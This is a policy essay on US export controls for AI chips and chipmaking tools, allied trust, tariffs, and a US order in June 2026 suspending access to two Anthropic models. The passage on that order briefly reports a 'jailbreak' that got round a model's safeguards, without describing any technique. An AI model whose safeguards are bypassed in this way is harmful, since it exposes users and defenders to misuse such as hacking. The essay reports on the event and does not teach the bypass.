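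In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200 to China, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power by the measure BIS uses. The government's share rose to 25%. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review and set the other terms. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Nvidia could sell China no more than half as many as it sold to American customers. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the administration planned to collect its 25% as an import tariff when the chips arrived from Taiwan for testing.

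Neither approval led to as much trade as Nvidia had hoped. Chinese regulators questioned the company about supposed security flaws in the H20 and discouraged firms from buying it, so Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the three months to October 2025. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers turned H200s away, but Beijing later approved some purchases. Faisal reports that by December 2026 the United States was still willing to license the H200, but Nvidia had stopped selling it. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

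### The subsidiaries rule and the truce

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its licence requirements for listed companies to any company that one or more of them owned by at least 50%. The Affiliates Rule was meant to stop listed companies from evading the controls by buying through new subsidiaries. It applied to chipmaking tools as well as chips, so American toolmakers would also have lost some Chinese customers.

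Ten days later, China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended its new controls, and the United States suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year from 10 November, six weeks after it took effect.

When the year ended, BIS extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). China then extended its concessions to the same date, including its waivers on critical minerals and its suspension of measures against 27 American firms, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said in September that two more months would give both sides time to see what they could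 do "on the economic front". The two governments had proposed $60 billion of mutual tariff cuts but had not settled the details.

The new date is awkward for Washington. If Congress passes the defence bill in December, the countdown to the MATCH Act's deadline for allies will start at about the time the White House has to decide whether to keep suspending one of its own controls. American diplomats might have to ask the Dutch to stop servicing Chinese factories while their colleagues offer Beijing another extension of the suspension.

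### Dependence and bargaining

The administration gave two reasons for its concessions. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. He also said the H20 licences were part of the agreement under which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. Bessent also said American negotiators had used the H20 in the talks.

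Beijing's response weakens the first reason. A country that wants to be self-reliant can turn down chips meant to keep it dependent, as Chinese officials did with the H20. They may have been protecting Huawei from competition, which would mean that Nvidia's chips were a real threat to it. But the sales could not hurt Huawei much if Beijing decided how many chips Chinese companies could buy.

Bargaining is easier to defend. American factories and arms makers needed the magnets, so keeping a new export control but losing the magnets might have made the country less secure. Critics reply that China learned it could get American controls removed by withholding minerals. The truce may have been the best choice available in October 2025 and still have encouraged China to use the same threat again.

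The bargain also puts allies at risk, because Washington can drop a control after they have acted on it. An early example is Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese owner had been on the Entity List since December 2024. On 30 September 2025, the day after BIS published the subsidiaries rule, the Dutch government took power over Nexperia's main decisions. It cited mismanagement and denied acting under American pressure. But court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to win an exemption. Within six weeks, Washington had suspended the rule, but the Dutch were still in a dispute with Beijing over the company.

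### What an ally might conclude

The inconsistency argument is that an ally asked to give up sales for security will doubt that security is the reason if the United States sells or bargains away the same advantage. In August 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, made a version of this argument, saying that by putting a price on its security concerns, the administration was signalling to allies as well as China that American principles were negotiable.

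How much an ally's trust should fall depends on what it thinks a sincere government would do. Suppose a Dutch official thinks there is a 70% chance that Washington wants the controls mainly for security and a 30% chance that it wants them mainly for commercial or bargaining advantage. The official expects a government of the first kind to approve H200 sales with a probability of 30%, and one of the second kind with a probability of 90%. After Trump approves the sales, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, gives this probability that the motive is security:

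(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 44%

In this invented example, the official goes from fairly confident to doubtful. But if the official accepts that a government worried about security might well sell chips to take customers from Huawei, and so raises that probability from 30% to 60%, trust falls only from 70% to 61%. The argument therefore gives an ally strong reason to lose trust only if selling chips is hard to reconcile with withholding tools.

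The sales can also make an ally less willing to cooperate even if its view of American motives doesn't change. If Chinese laboratories can buy H200s, a Dutch servicing ban that reduces Huawei's output would take away a smaller share of the laboratories' computing power, so it would do less for Dutch security while costing ASML just as much.

American chip sales to China matter less where an ally has its own reasons for a control, as the Netherlands does for EUV machines. The sales are more likely to undermine a servicing ban, because so far the pressure for one has come mainly from Washington.

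### Chips wear out, but tools build an industry

Defenders of the administration can reply that chips differ from chipmaking tools. A chip loses most of its value within about five years, and its buyer must then return to Nvidia. A lithography machine can help make new chips for decades, and each machine China buys brings it closer to not needing Nvidia.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. For $60 million, a Chinese company could buy about 2,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, or one of ASML's older immersion machines. Suppose the machine exposes 200 wafers an hour for 6,000 hours a year, and each wafer of AI chips needs 40 exposures. The machine could then handle 30,000 wafers a year, enough for 600,000 chips if each wafer produced 20 working ones. The factory would need many other tools and considerable skill, and each chip would be much weaker than Nvidia's. But the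 machine would keep adding to China's supply long after the 2,000 accelerators were out of date.

So a government can sell chips and withhold tools without contradicting itself, provided it is planning for decades. The case is much weaker if the contest will be decided in the next two or three years. A machine that ASML ships in 2027 has to be installed and tested before it adds to production, while an H200 is useful within weeks of arriving. An official who expects a decisive AI system by 2028 should therefore worry about chips at least as much as tools. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2027 support this. An official who asks allies for urgent help by arguing that the race is nearly over can't easily defend the H200 decision by saying that chips wear out.

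The administration has not kept to the distinction either. It has bargained over China's ability to make chips as well as its ability to buy them. In May 2025 it restricted sales to China of the software that engineers use to design chips, which, like tools, helps to build an industry. It lifted the restriction in July as part of the trade talks. The suspended subsidiaries rule also covered tools, so since November 2025 an unlisted subsidiary of a listed chipmaker has again been able to buy many American machines without the licence its parent would need.

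ASML defends its own sales with the administration's argument for selling chips. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese state media report citing Reuters, reports that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. If selling H200s keeps China dependent on Nvidia, selling immersion machines might keep it dependent on ASML. The parallel is imperfect, since a factory that depends on ASML can still use its machines to make rivals to Nvidia's chips. But a Dutch minister could still reasonably ask why only the American company may rely on this argument.

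### What allied officials have said

Allied ministers have made little public use of the inconsistency argument. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has objected mainly to coercion. In June 2026 he said that export control works best when countries cooperate "out of conviction", and that the sales concerned the core of the Dutch economy, NL Times reports. In November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). Neither complaint depends on the United States having sold H20 chips to China.

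Doubt about American motives also predates those sales. In September 2024, while the Biden administration was tightening the controls, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said it was becoming harder to argue that the restrictions were about national security, because they seemed increasingly economic. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the timing suggests that American chip sales did not create the suspicion, even if they gave sceptics a better example.

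Ministers' silence is weak evidence that the sales did no damage. A Dutch minister who complained about H200 sales would risk prompting Washington to ban them, which would leave him with one less reason to refuse a ban on ASML's machines. He would also annoy a president whose goodwill he needed. If the Dutch cooperate out of conviction, as Sjoerdsma says, American behaviour probably matters to them more than his public statements suggest.

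South Korea's position is more complicated, because its companies profit when Nvidia sells to China. The H20 and H200 both use high-bandwidth memory. Samsung and SK Hynix may not sell that memory to China as a separate component, but Nvidia can sell it there inside a finished, licensed accelerator. The restriction has a good security reason, since Huawei could put separately sold memory into its own chips, but it also has an obvious commercial benefit for an American company.

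In August 2025, the month of the 15% agreement, BIS announced that it would withdraw Samsung and SK Hynix's open-ended permission to bring American tools into their Chinese plants. It later gave them yearly licences. To an official in Seoul, the United States was relaxing its rules for an American company's Chinese customers while tightening them for South Korean companies' factories. That could cause resentment even if everyone in Seoul agreed that China was a threat.

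The timing of allied controls suggests, but does not show, that the allies lost confidence in American policy. The most recent Dutch tightening took effect in April 2025, the month Washington stopped H20 sales to China. But ChinaTalk notes that the United States did not substantively update its own controls on chips and tools between December 2024 and June 2026, so the allies may simply have had no new American rules to match.

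### How the Megaspeed affair changed American politics

Members of both parties in Congress had opposed the sales from the start. The Gain AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China, but in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to keep it out of the annual defence bill, Faisal reports. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press Trump on his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

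The Megaspeed affair weakened the opponents of stricter controls. *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a CNN investigation, reports that the Singapore company grew in three years from an inactive Chinese gaming subsidiary into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips.

Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later, on 23 November. Within hours, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia on the Entity List. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Megaspeed says it has complied with the law.

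Jensen Huang had been perhaps the most influential opponent of strict controls in Washington. Reiners credits him with almost single-handedly persuading Trump to enforce the rules on Nvidia's chips laxly, and thinks the MATCH Act was unlikely to pass until the scandal. Reiners probably overstates the scandal's effect, since Chow reported that the MATCH Act and two chip bills were already heading for the defence bill in July, but it did make the bills much harder to remove. By early December Huang was telling senators that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, and Nvidia had announced that it would make many foreign cloud customers install software to track its processors.

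### The AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts

The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling chips as good as Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill would also require licences for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, Shepardson and Freifeld report.

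The 30-day review may be weaker than it sounds. If Congress had to pass a joint resolution to block a licence, as it does to block an arms sale, the president could veto it. Congress has never overridden such a veto on an arms sale. The law would still force an administration to defend a licence in public before a shipment left.

The Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would make the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether they had reached China illegally. One option is to have the chip answer a signal from a server in a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, too close to be in mainland China. Another is to inspect the buyer's stock regularly.

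Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a House committee's March 2026 version of the bill gave officials up to a year to impose the requirement and did not mandate surprise inspections. Rehman has no legal background, but the concern about inspections is sensible, because a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips to replace the missing ones.

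### Would stricter American law restore credibility?

A law could reassure allies in a way that a regulation can't. ChinaTalk compares the MATCH Act to the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, with which Congress kept presidents from trading away American arms sales to Taiwan. If Congress wrote the controls on tools into law, a Dutch minister would have less reason to fear that Washington would demand a ban from the Netherlands and then bargain away its own. Bessent has said that such laws help him too, because he can tell Chinese negotiators to take their complaints to Congress.

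The chip provisions would reassure allies less. They would prohibit Blackwell sales that the administration was not allowing anyway, so Nvidia would lose very little existing business, while ASML could lose much of its China business, which it expects to provide about a fifth of its sales this year. Exports of the H200 could still be licensed, and the Blackwell ban could end in mid-2028, while Dutch restrictions on ASML have no comparable expiry date. The bills would make American policy stricter, but the Dutch could still reasonably say that they were bearing more of the cost.

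Trump could also choose not to enforce the toughest provisions. Reiners notes that Trump has tried both to protect Nvidia and to keep good relations with Xi, so an ally that already doubted the administration's commitment would want to see how it used the new laws.

Consistency also would not answer the objection that Dutch ministers make most often. Even if the United States stopped all chip sales to China, the MATCH Act could still override Dutch export law. The United States could do the most for its credibility by making a sacrifice of its own. It will have a chance on 10 January, when it must either let the subsidiaries rule take effect and risk losing access to Chinese minerals, or suspend the rule again.

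## Allies as customers and rivals: access, tariffs and factories

Allied governments also judge Washington by how it treats them. An ally is a partner if it has a say in the rules, a customer if it mainly buys American systems, and a rival if Washington wants to move its industry to the United States. One country can be all three. In 2025 South Korea joined Pax Silica, arranged to buy about 260,000 of Nvidia's accelerators, and promised $350 billion of investment in the United States to avoid higher tariffs.

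Whether Washington treats an ally as a partner or as a customer or rival matters for controls on chipmaking tools. A partner can expect to help shape the next export control, while a customer or rival is asked to give up sales for the sake of a lead that belongs mostly to American companies. The fourth premise describes this kind of reason to refuse.

### Ranking countries by access to chips

In January 2025, its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), 18 allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, would keep almost unrestricted access to American AI chips. Most other countries were in a middle tier, which limited how much computing power they could import, and China and other adversaries were in the bottom tier. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*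 explained that cloud companies build data centres wherever power is cheap, and that each new site is another place from which chips could reach China.

BIS based the middle-tier limit on a score for each chip's processing power. Rhodium Group reports that a country could import chips with a combined score of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. Nvidia's H100, then a leading accelerator, scores about 15,800, so the cap came to roughly 50,000 chips. The American company xAI installed twice that many in a single data centre in 2024.

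A middle-tier country could get more chips than its cap allowed. According to the law firm Steptoe, orders of up to 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap, and companies could double their volume if their government signed an agreement with Washington. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, explains that these governments would have had to align their policies with American export controls. BIS was therefore offering chips in return for alignment, but mostly to countries that made no advanced chipmaking tools. The Netherlands and Japan, which made such tools, got the best terms without having to promise anything new.

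The rule also split the European Union. *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing on the European Parliament's website, lists 17 member states left outside the top tier, including Poland, Portugal, Austria and the three Baltic countries. Goods normally move freely inside the EU, but a German company sending accelerators to its own data centre in Warsaw would have needed American permission or a share of Poland's allowance.

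Two European commissioners replied in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by Lithuania's Foreign Ministry, complained of artificial divisions in the single market. Lithuania had a particular reason to feel badly treated. In 2021 it had let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under its own name, and China had blocked Lithuanian exports in response. A little over three years later, Washington ranked Lithuania below countries that had never taken such a risk.

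The AI diffusion rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with "dozens of countries". No European country had lost chips under the rule's cap, but the allies had learned that Washington could rank them without their agreement. Only the four supplier countries and a few others could be confident of ranking high.

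### Selling allies the whole system

The Trump administration preferred to sell, and in July 2025 the president created the American AI exports programme, which is meant to bundle chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications into complete systems for foreign buyers. The American companies selected get faster export licences, priority for federal credit and help from US officials in dealing with foreign governments, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

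Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that the plan aims to tie other countries to American technology, much as offices came to depend on Microsoft's software. The criticism is fair in that American companies assemble the export packages, American officials choose among them, and allied governments decide only whether to buy. An ally can still get a good deal as a customer, and Chatham House thought Britain could benefit if the plan led American companies to release more open models.

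A customer's dependence on the United States varies with what it buys. An accelerator keeps working after delivery, so a later American ban stops only replacements and support. A company that downloads an open model can run it on its own machines for as long as it likes. A closed model runs on its developer's servers and customers use it over the internet, so the developer can cut off every foreign user within hours if Washington orders it to. A complete American package may contain all three, and the closed model is the easiest to withdraw.

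Washington has also used sales agreements to seek cooperation on export controls. In August 2025 the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt US-style security requirements to keep technology from leaking. In October Malaysia agreed to align with American export controls and to stop its companies from backfilling. Mintz (2025), an American law firm, reports that Malaysian firms committed in the same deal to buy about $150 billion of American chips, aircraft equipment and data-centre equipment over five years.

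These agreements suggest that a government treated as a customer may still cooperate. But the EU and Malaysia signed partly to escape high tariffs, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that Trump had used to get the deals. Although he turned to other tariff laws, an ally that had promised alignment in return for tariff relief now had less reason to keep its promise.

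### Tariffs that reward moving factories

Trump has often said that Taiwan stole America's chip business. In August 2025 he threatened a 100% tariff on imported chips, with an exemption for companies building factories in the United States. The tariff he imposed in January 2026 was much narrower. It was 25% and covered certain advanced accelerators, including H200s bound for China, but not chips for American data centres, so American AI companies could keep importing the accelerators TSMC made for them. Trump left a broader tariff for later, with relief for companies that invested in American production.

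The Taiwanese government made a deal with Washington the next day. Taiwan's companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and its government would guarantee at least another $250 billion of credit. In return, Washington lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15% and promised companies relief from chip tariffs depending on how much they build in America.

Suppose a Taiwanese company is building an American factory that will process 20,000 wafers a month. During construction, it can import the equivalent of 2.5 times that capacity, or 50,000 wafers a month, free of the chip tariff. Once the factory is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times capacity, or 30,000 wafers a month, so the company has to start another factory if it wants to keep the larger allowance.

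Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the goal was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, who had led the negotiations, said in February that this was impossible. Her government had to worry about security as well as jobs. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their factories gives the United States a reason to defend the island, so moving the factories could make Taiwan less safe. American officials can reply that a war or blockade would cut off nearly all the best chips, so the whole alliance would be safer if some were made elsewhere. Both concerns are reasonable, but Taiwan would bear the risk of a move that brings factories to the United States.

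South Korea's terms were also hard. It agreed in July 2025 to invest $350 billion in return for a 15% tariff on its goods instead of 25%. Korean officials warned that paying so much in cash could destabilise their currency. The final terms, in November, reserved $150 billion for shipbuilding and limited the rest to $20 billion a year. Washington also promised South Korea chip tariffs no worse than those in any later deal covering as much chip trade, which in practice meant a deal with Taiwan.

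While these talks were under way, American immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery factory that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. President Lee Jae-myung warned that Korean companies would hesitate to invest if their workers could not get visas. Many of those detained were specialists who were there to install equipment, and new chip factories need such specialists too.

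In 2025 the US government took a 10% stake in Intel, which competes with TSMC and Samsung to make chips for other companies. The government therefore sets tariffs on Taiwanese and Korean chips while owning part of an American rival. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the stake as a warning sign for Europeans.

This rivalry doesn't prove the premise for the tool controls, because it falls mainly on Taiwan and South Korea, which mainly make chips rather than the machines that Washington wants to keep from China. Moving chip factories to Arizona or Texas doesn't reduce the need for ASML, since those factories need its EUV machines too. It may even strengthen the Dutch position, because American workers would then depend directly on Dutch deliveries.

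Tariff pressure did not stop Taiwan from helping either. In June 2025, while negotiating with Washington, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of foreign buyers that Taiwanese exporters need a licence to supply. Taiwan had its own reasons to fear Chinese chipmaking, and the discovery of a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei accelerator had embarrassed it. Its decision suggests that an ally can resent American economic policy and still tighten its controls when it feels threatened by China.

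### Permission to run Korean factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix have been caught most directly between American security and industrial policy. Both companies make memory chips in China, Samsung in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Wuxi and Dalian. By common estimates, Xi'an supplies at least a third of Samsung's flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, and Wuxi supplies about 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. These factories need a steady supply of American tools and parts.

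In October 2023 BIS made the companies' one-year permissions open-ended, so the companies could import approved American tools without applying each time. BIS announced a return to yearly licences on 29 August 2025, four days after Lee visited Trump in Washington. It approved the first ones only at the end of December, just before the old permissions expired.

BIS said it would license what the factories needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. The restriction has a security purpose, because Beijing could seize a modern factory on its territory or pressure its owner. But BIS also described the old permission as a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, so Seoul could see the change as help for Micron, the American memory maker.

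Yearly licences let Washington ask for something else every December. They also make planning difficult, because memory factories must upgrade regularly to keep costs down and companies may order tools many months ahead. If Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories fall behind, the two companies could lose some of their customers in China to CXMT and YMTC, Chinese companies that American policy is supposed to restrain.

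South Korea accepted the yearly licences, but it depends on American troops, and its companies could not easily run the factories without American tools. Its acceptance is therefore poor evidence of what it would do if it were free to choose.

### The model withdrawal of June 2026

American controls on AI had mostly concerned chips until 12 June 2026. That day, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. Lawfare, an American site on national security law, describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

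Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. It had restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and strong hacking abilities, to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. It said it had seen only a narrow technique, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the order gave no details that would let an outsider judge.

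Users in allied countries lost both models, though Anthropic's older models stayed available. Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump's Anthropic Crackdown Sets Off AI Alarms for US Allies* that banks and law firms were among those affected. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it only days later.

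The economic harm was probably small. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and could do most of the same work, and that European public services did not yet rely on the leading American models. Cyberdefence was the main exception, because a bank that cannot use the best model to find flaws in its software is vulnerable if attackers can use one.

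Britain had more reason than most to expect an exemption, because its AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The British government asked for one at the G7 summit in France, and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). On 26 June the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos, but only to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide the next day.

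For the first two weeks, Americans lost access to the same models as everyone else. Shamir thinks the government may have wanted to stop Fable for all users and used export control law because it was the quickest way. If so, the order shows little about how Washington regards its allies. The partial release shows more, because by then officials could choose which organisations to trust, and they chose only American ones.

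Allied politicians reacted angrily. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, warned that "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the ban showed that the American government saw Europe as an enemy, according to The Edge Singapore.

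The uncertainty continued after the ban ended. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it broadly only after officials approved in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the administration reportedly completed its framework for such models in August but did not publish it. By October it was still unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. Allies therefore cannot tell when they will get the next model, or whether they will get it at all.

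### Have the allies started to hedge?

An ally that doubts it can rely on American supply can build its own AI, use Chinese models or withhold help that Washington wants. There is good evidence that some Europeans are trying to build their own. In early June, the EU announced a plan to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. A group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK also announced that they would design a British frontier model. On 16 June, the French prime minister said France would adopt a model based on technology from the French company Mistral (Kim, 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*).

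The June order cannot have caused all of this, because the EU presented its plan before the order and the French government is unlikely to have chosen a supplier in four days. The order gave politicians a better argument for plans they already had, and it may yet help them get funding.

Money is the main obstacle. Clemens Fuest, head of Germany's ifo Institute, said in June that Europe had less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% in the United States, DW reports. Shamir adds that the EU had scaled down its plans for large AI data centres and repeatedly delayed the law meant to support them. Europe would also have to fill new data centres largely with Nvidia chips, so a French company might escape the risk of losing an American model but become more exposed to American chip controls.

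Chinese models are a cheaper alternative. Singapore's national AI programme has built on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to RUSI. Singapore is a US partner rather than a treaty ally, but it signed Pax Silica. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses, because a buyer can run an open model with relatively little risk. But companies were already choosing these models for their price before the June order, and nobody has shown that the order made allied customers switch in large numbers.

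There is even less evidence that allies have withheld cooperation on chipmaking tools in response. Shamir argues that Washington can't indefinitely restrict American models while relying on allied components. Shamir also suggests that middle powers could use their place in the chip supply chain as leverage, but doesn't report that any have done so. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes allied anger over the MATCH Act, but that anger began before the June order.

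Events in late June point the other way. The Netherlands and the European Commission both signed Pax Silica while their citizens still could not use Fable or Mythos. The pact required little of them, but a government determined to punish Washington could easily have delayed signing. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with American ones, said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that the governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

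The evidence for the fourth premise is therefore stronger on allies' motives than on their behaviour. Tariffs, yearly permissions and the June order gave allies understandable reasons to want more independence. So far they have acted on those reasons mainly in choosing and funding AI, where hedging is legal, popular and unlikely to provoke Washington. Refusing to restrict ASML would challenge Washington much more directly.

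### Access as an incentive

The opposing argument is that allies tolerate a lot because they want what American companies make. Even after the June order, the Commission said it looked forward to intensifying its talks with Anthropic. Britain responded to the ban by asking for access. Leicht doubted that foreign resentment would make the administration reconsider, because no other country was close to the United States in data centres or chip production. If an ally has no better supplier, Washington can offer it chips and models in return for controls on tools.

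The United Arab Emirates shows that such an exchange can work. Under American pressure, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, began removing Huawei equipment in 2023 and sold its holdings in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. In May 2025 the two governments announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates would reportedly receive up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. An Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, later told Axios that Washington should include trusted partners when it sets controls, so that all of them apply similar standards and none has the rules imposed on it.

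The Emirates had a lot to gain because they needed American permission to buy large numbers of advanced chips. The Netherlands was in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule and can already buy them. Washington could turn ordinary chip sales into an incentive only by first threatening to stop them, and the Dutch would then see the offer as a threat. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, recommends balancing restrictions with active promotion of American computing power and AI to allies. For the Netherlands, that promotion would have to offer something it cannot get now.

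Early access to the strongest new models might qualify. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* reports that Lutnick raised the idea of privileged access for "trusted partners" at the G7 summit, though it was not yet clear whether the partners would be countries or companies. The leaders discussed the scheme but did not finalize it, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Such access would help an ally find weaknesses in its banks, hospitals and power grid before attackers did. It would also cost the United States little, since a developer can give another government access without building anything.

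The value of guaranteed early access would depend on whether the ally believed it would last. Suppose an ally would value that access at $2 billion over five years but sees a 40% chance that Washington will cut it off before the ally gets any benefit. The ally would then have to spend $500 million replacing systems built around American models. The offer is therefore worth 60% of $2 billion minus 40% of $500 million, or $1 billion. In this invented example, doubt about American reliability halves the offer's value.

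Washington could restore much of that value by publishing the criteria for trusted partners, giving notice before withdrawing a model and letting allies appeal. The June order did none of this. CEPA warns that access at Washington's discretion would leave allies scrambling for a place on the list. That might suit an administration that wants leverage over them, but it would be less useful for persuading the Dutch parliament to accept a permanent loss of sales in China.

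Even guaranteed access would mainly benefit organizations that don't bear the losses from export controls. Dutch banks, hospitals and ministries would get better tools for defending their computers, while ASML and its suppliers would lose their Chinese business.

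## Who pays: lost sales, Chinese retaliation and compensation

A Dutch or Japanese minister who proposes a wider export control has to tell parliament what it would cost and who would pay. Whatever Washington's motives, ASML would lose Chinese customers under a servicing ban, and Beijing might retaliate. Judging the fourth premise therefore requires separating the costs of the controls themselves from those that the pursuit of American dominance adds.

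### What the toolmakers earn in China

All five leading toolmakers still depend heavily on Chinese customers:

| Company | Period | China's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 2026 (company forecast) | about 20% |
| Tokyo Electron | Year to March 2025 | about 40% |
| Applied Materials | Year to October 2025 | 30% |
| Lam Research | Year to June 2025 | 34% |
| KLA | Year to June 2025 | 33% |

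Tokyo Electron's share has probably fallen since, because the largest Japanese toolmakers sold less to China in the following year. ASML's share has also fallen, but mainly because its other business grew. ASML expects total sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026). A fifth of that would be about €8.9 billion, slightly less than the roughly €9.5 billion it earned in China in 2025. Pascoe reports that ASML earns around half its revenue in China, which is far too high.

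ASML's quarterly results do not list its Chinese servicing revenue separately, but it can be estimated. The company earned €24.5 billion from machines in 2025 and €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades, according to *Financial performance*, part of its annual report for that year. Chinese customers bought 33% of the machines by value, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*, or about €8.1 billion worth. If ASML earned €9.5 billion in China in total, the remaining €1.4 billion came from servicing and upgrades. Because the percentages are rounded, the true figure could be between €1.1 billion and €1.7 billion.

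That is close to the $1–1.5 billion that IO+ calls the usual estimate, and about 4% of ASML's revenue. ChinaTalk suggests that servicing in China can bring in as much as 25% of an allied company's income, but at ASML, servicing and upgrades contribute 25% worldwide.

### What a ban would cost ASML in a year

Suppose that in 2026 ASML could neither sell immersion DUV machines to Chinese-owned factories nor service those already there. A rough estimate of its loss needs four assumptions:

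- Without a ban, ASML would sell these factories 70 immersion machines at €60 million each. China bought about 90 in 2024, but its spending has fallen since, and other customers now compete for the roughly 130 machines that ASML (2026) can build this year.
- Servicing and upgrades in China bring in €1.4 billion a year, as in 2025, and 70% of that would stop.
- ASML could sell half of the 70 machines to customers elsewhere.
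- ASML keeps 53% of its revenue as gross profit, as in 2025.

| | Lost revenue (€ billion) | Lost gross profit (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Servicing and upgrades | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total if ASML resells none of the machines | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Total if ASML resells half of them | 3.1 | 1.6 |

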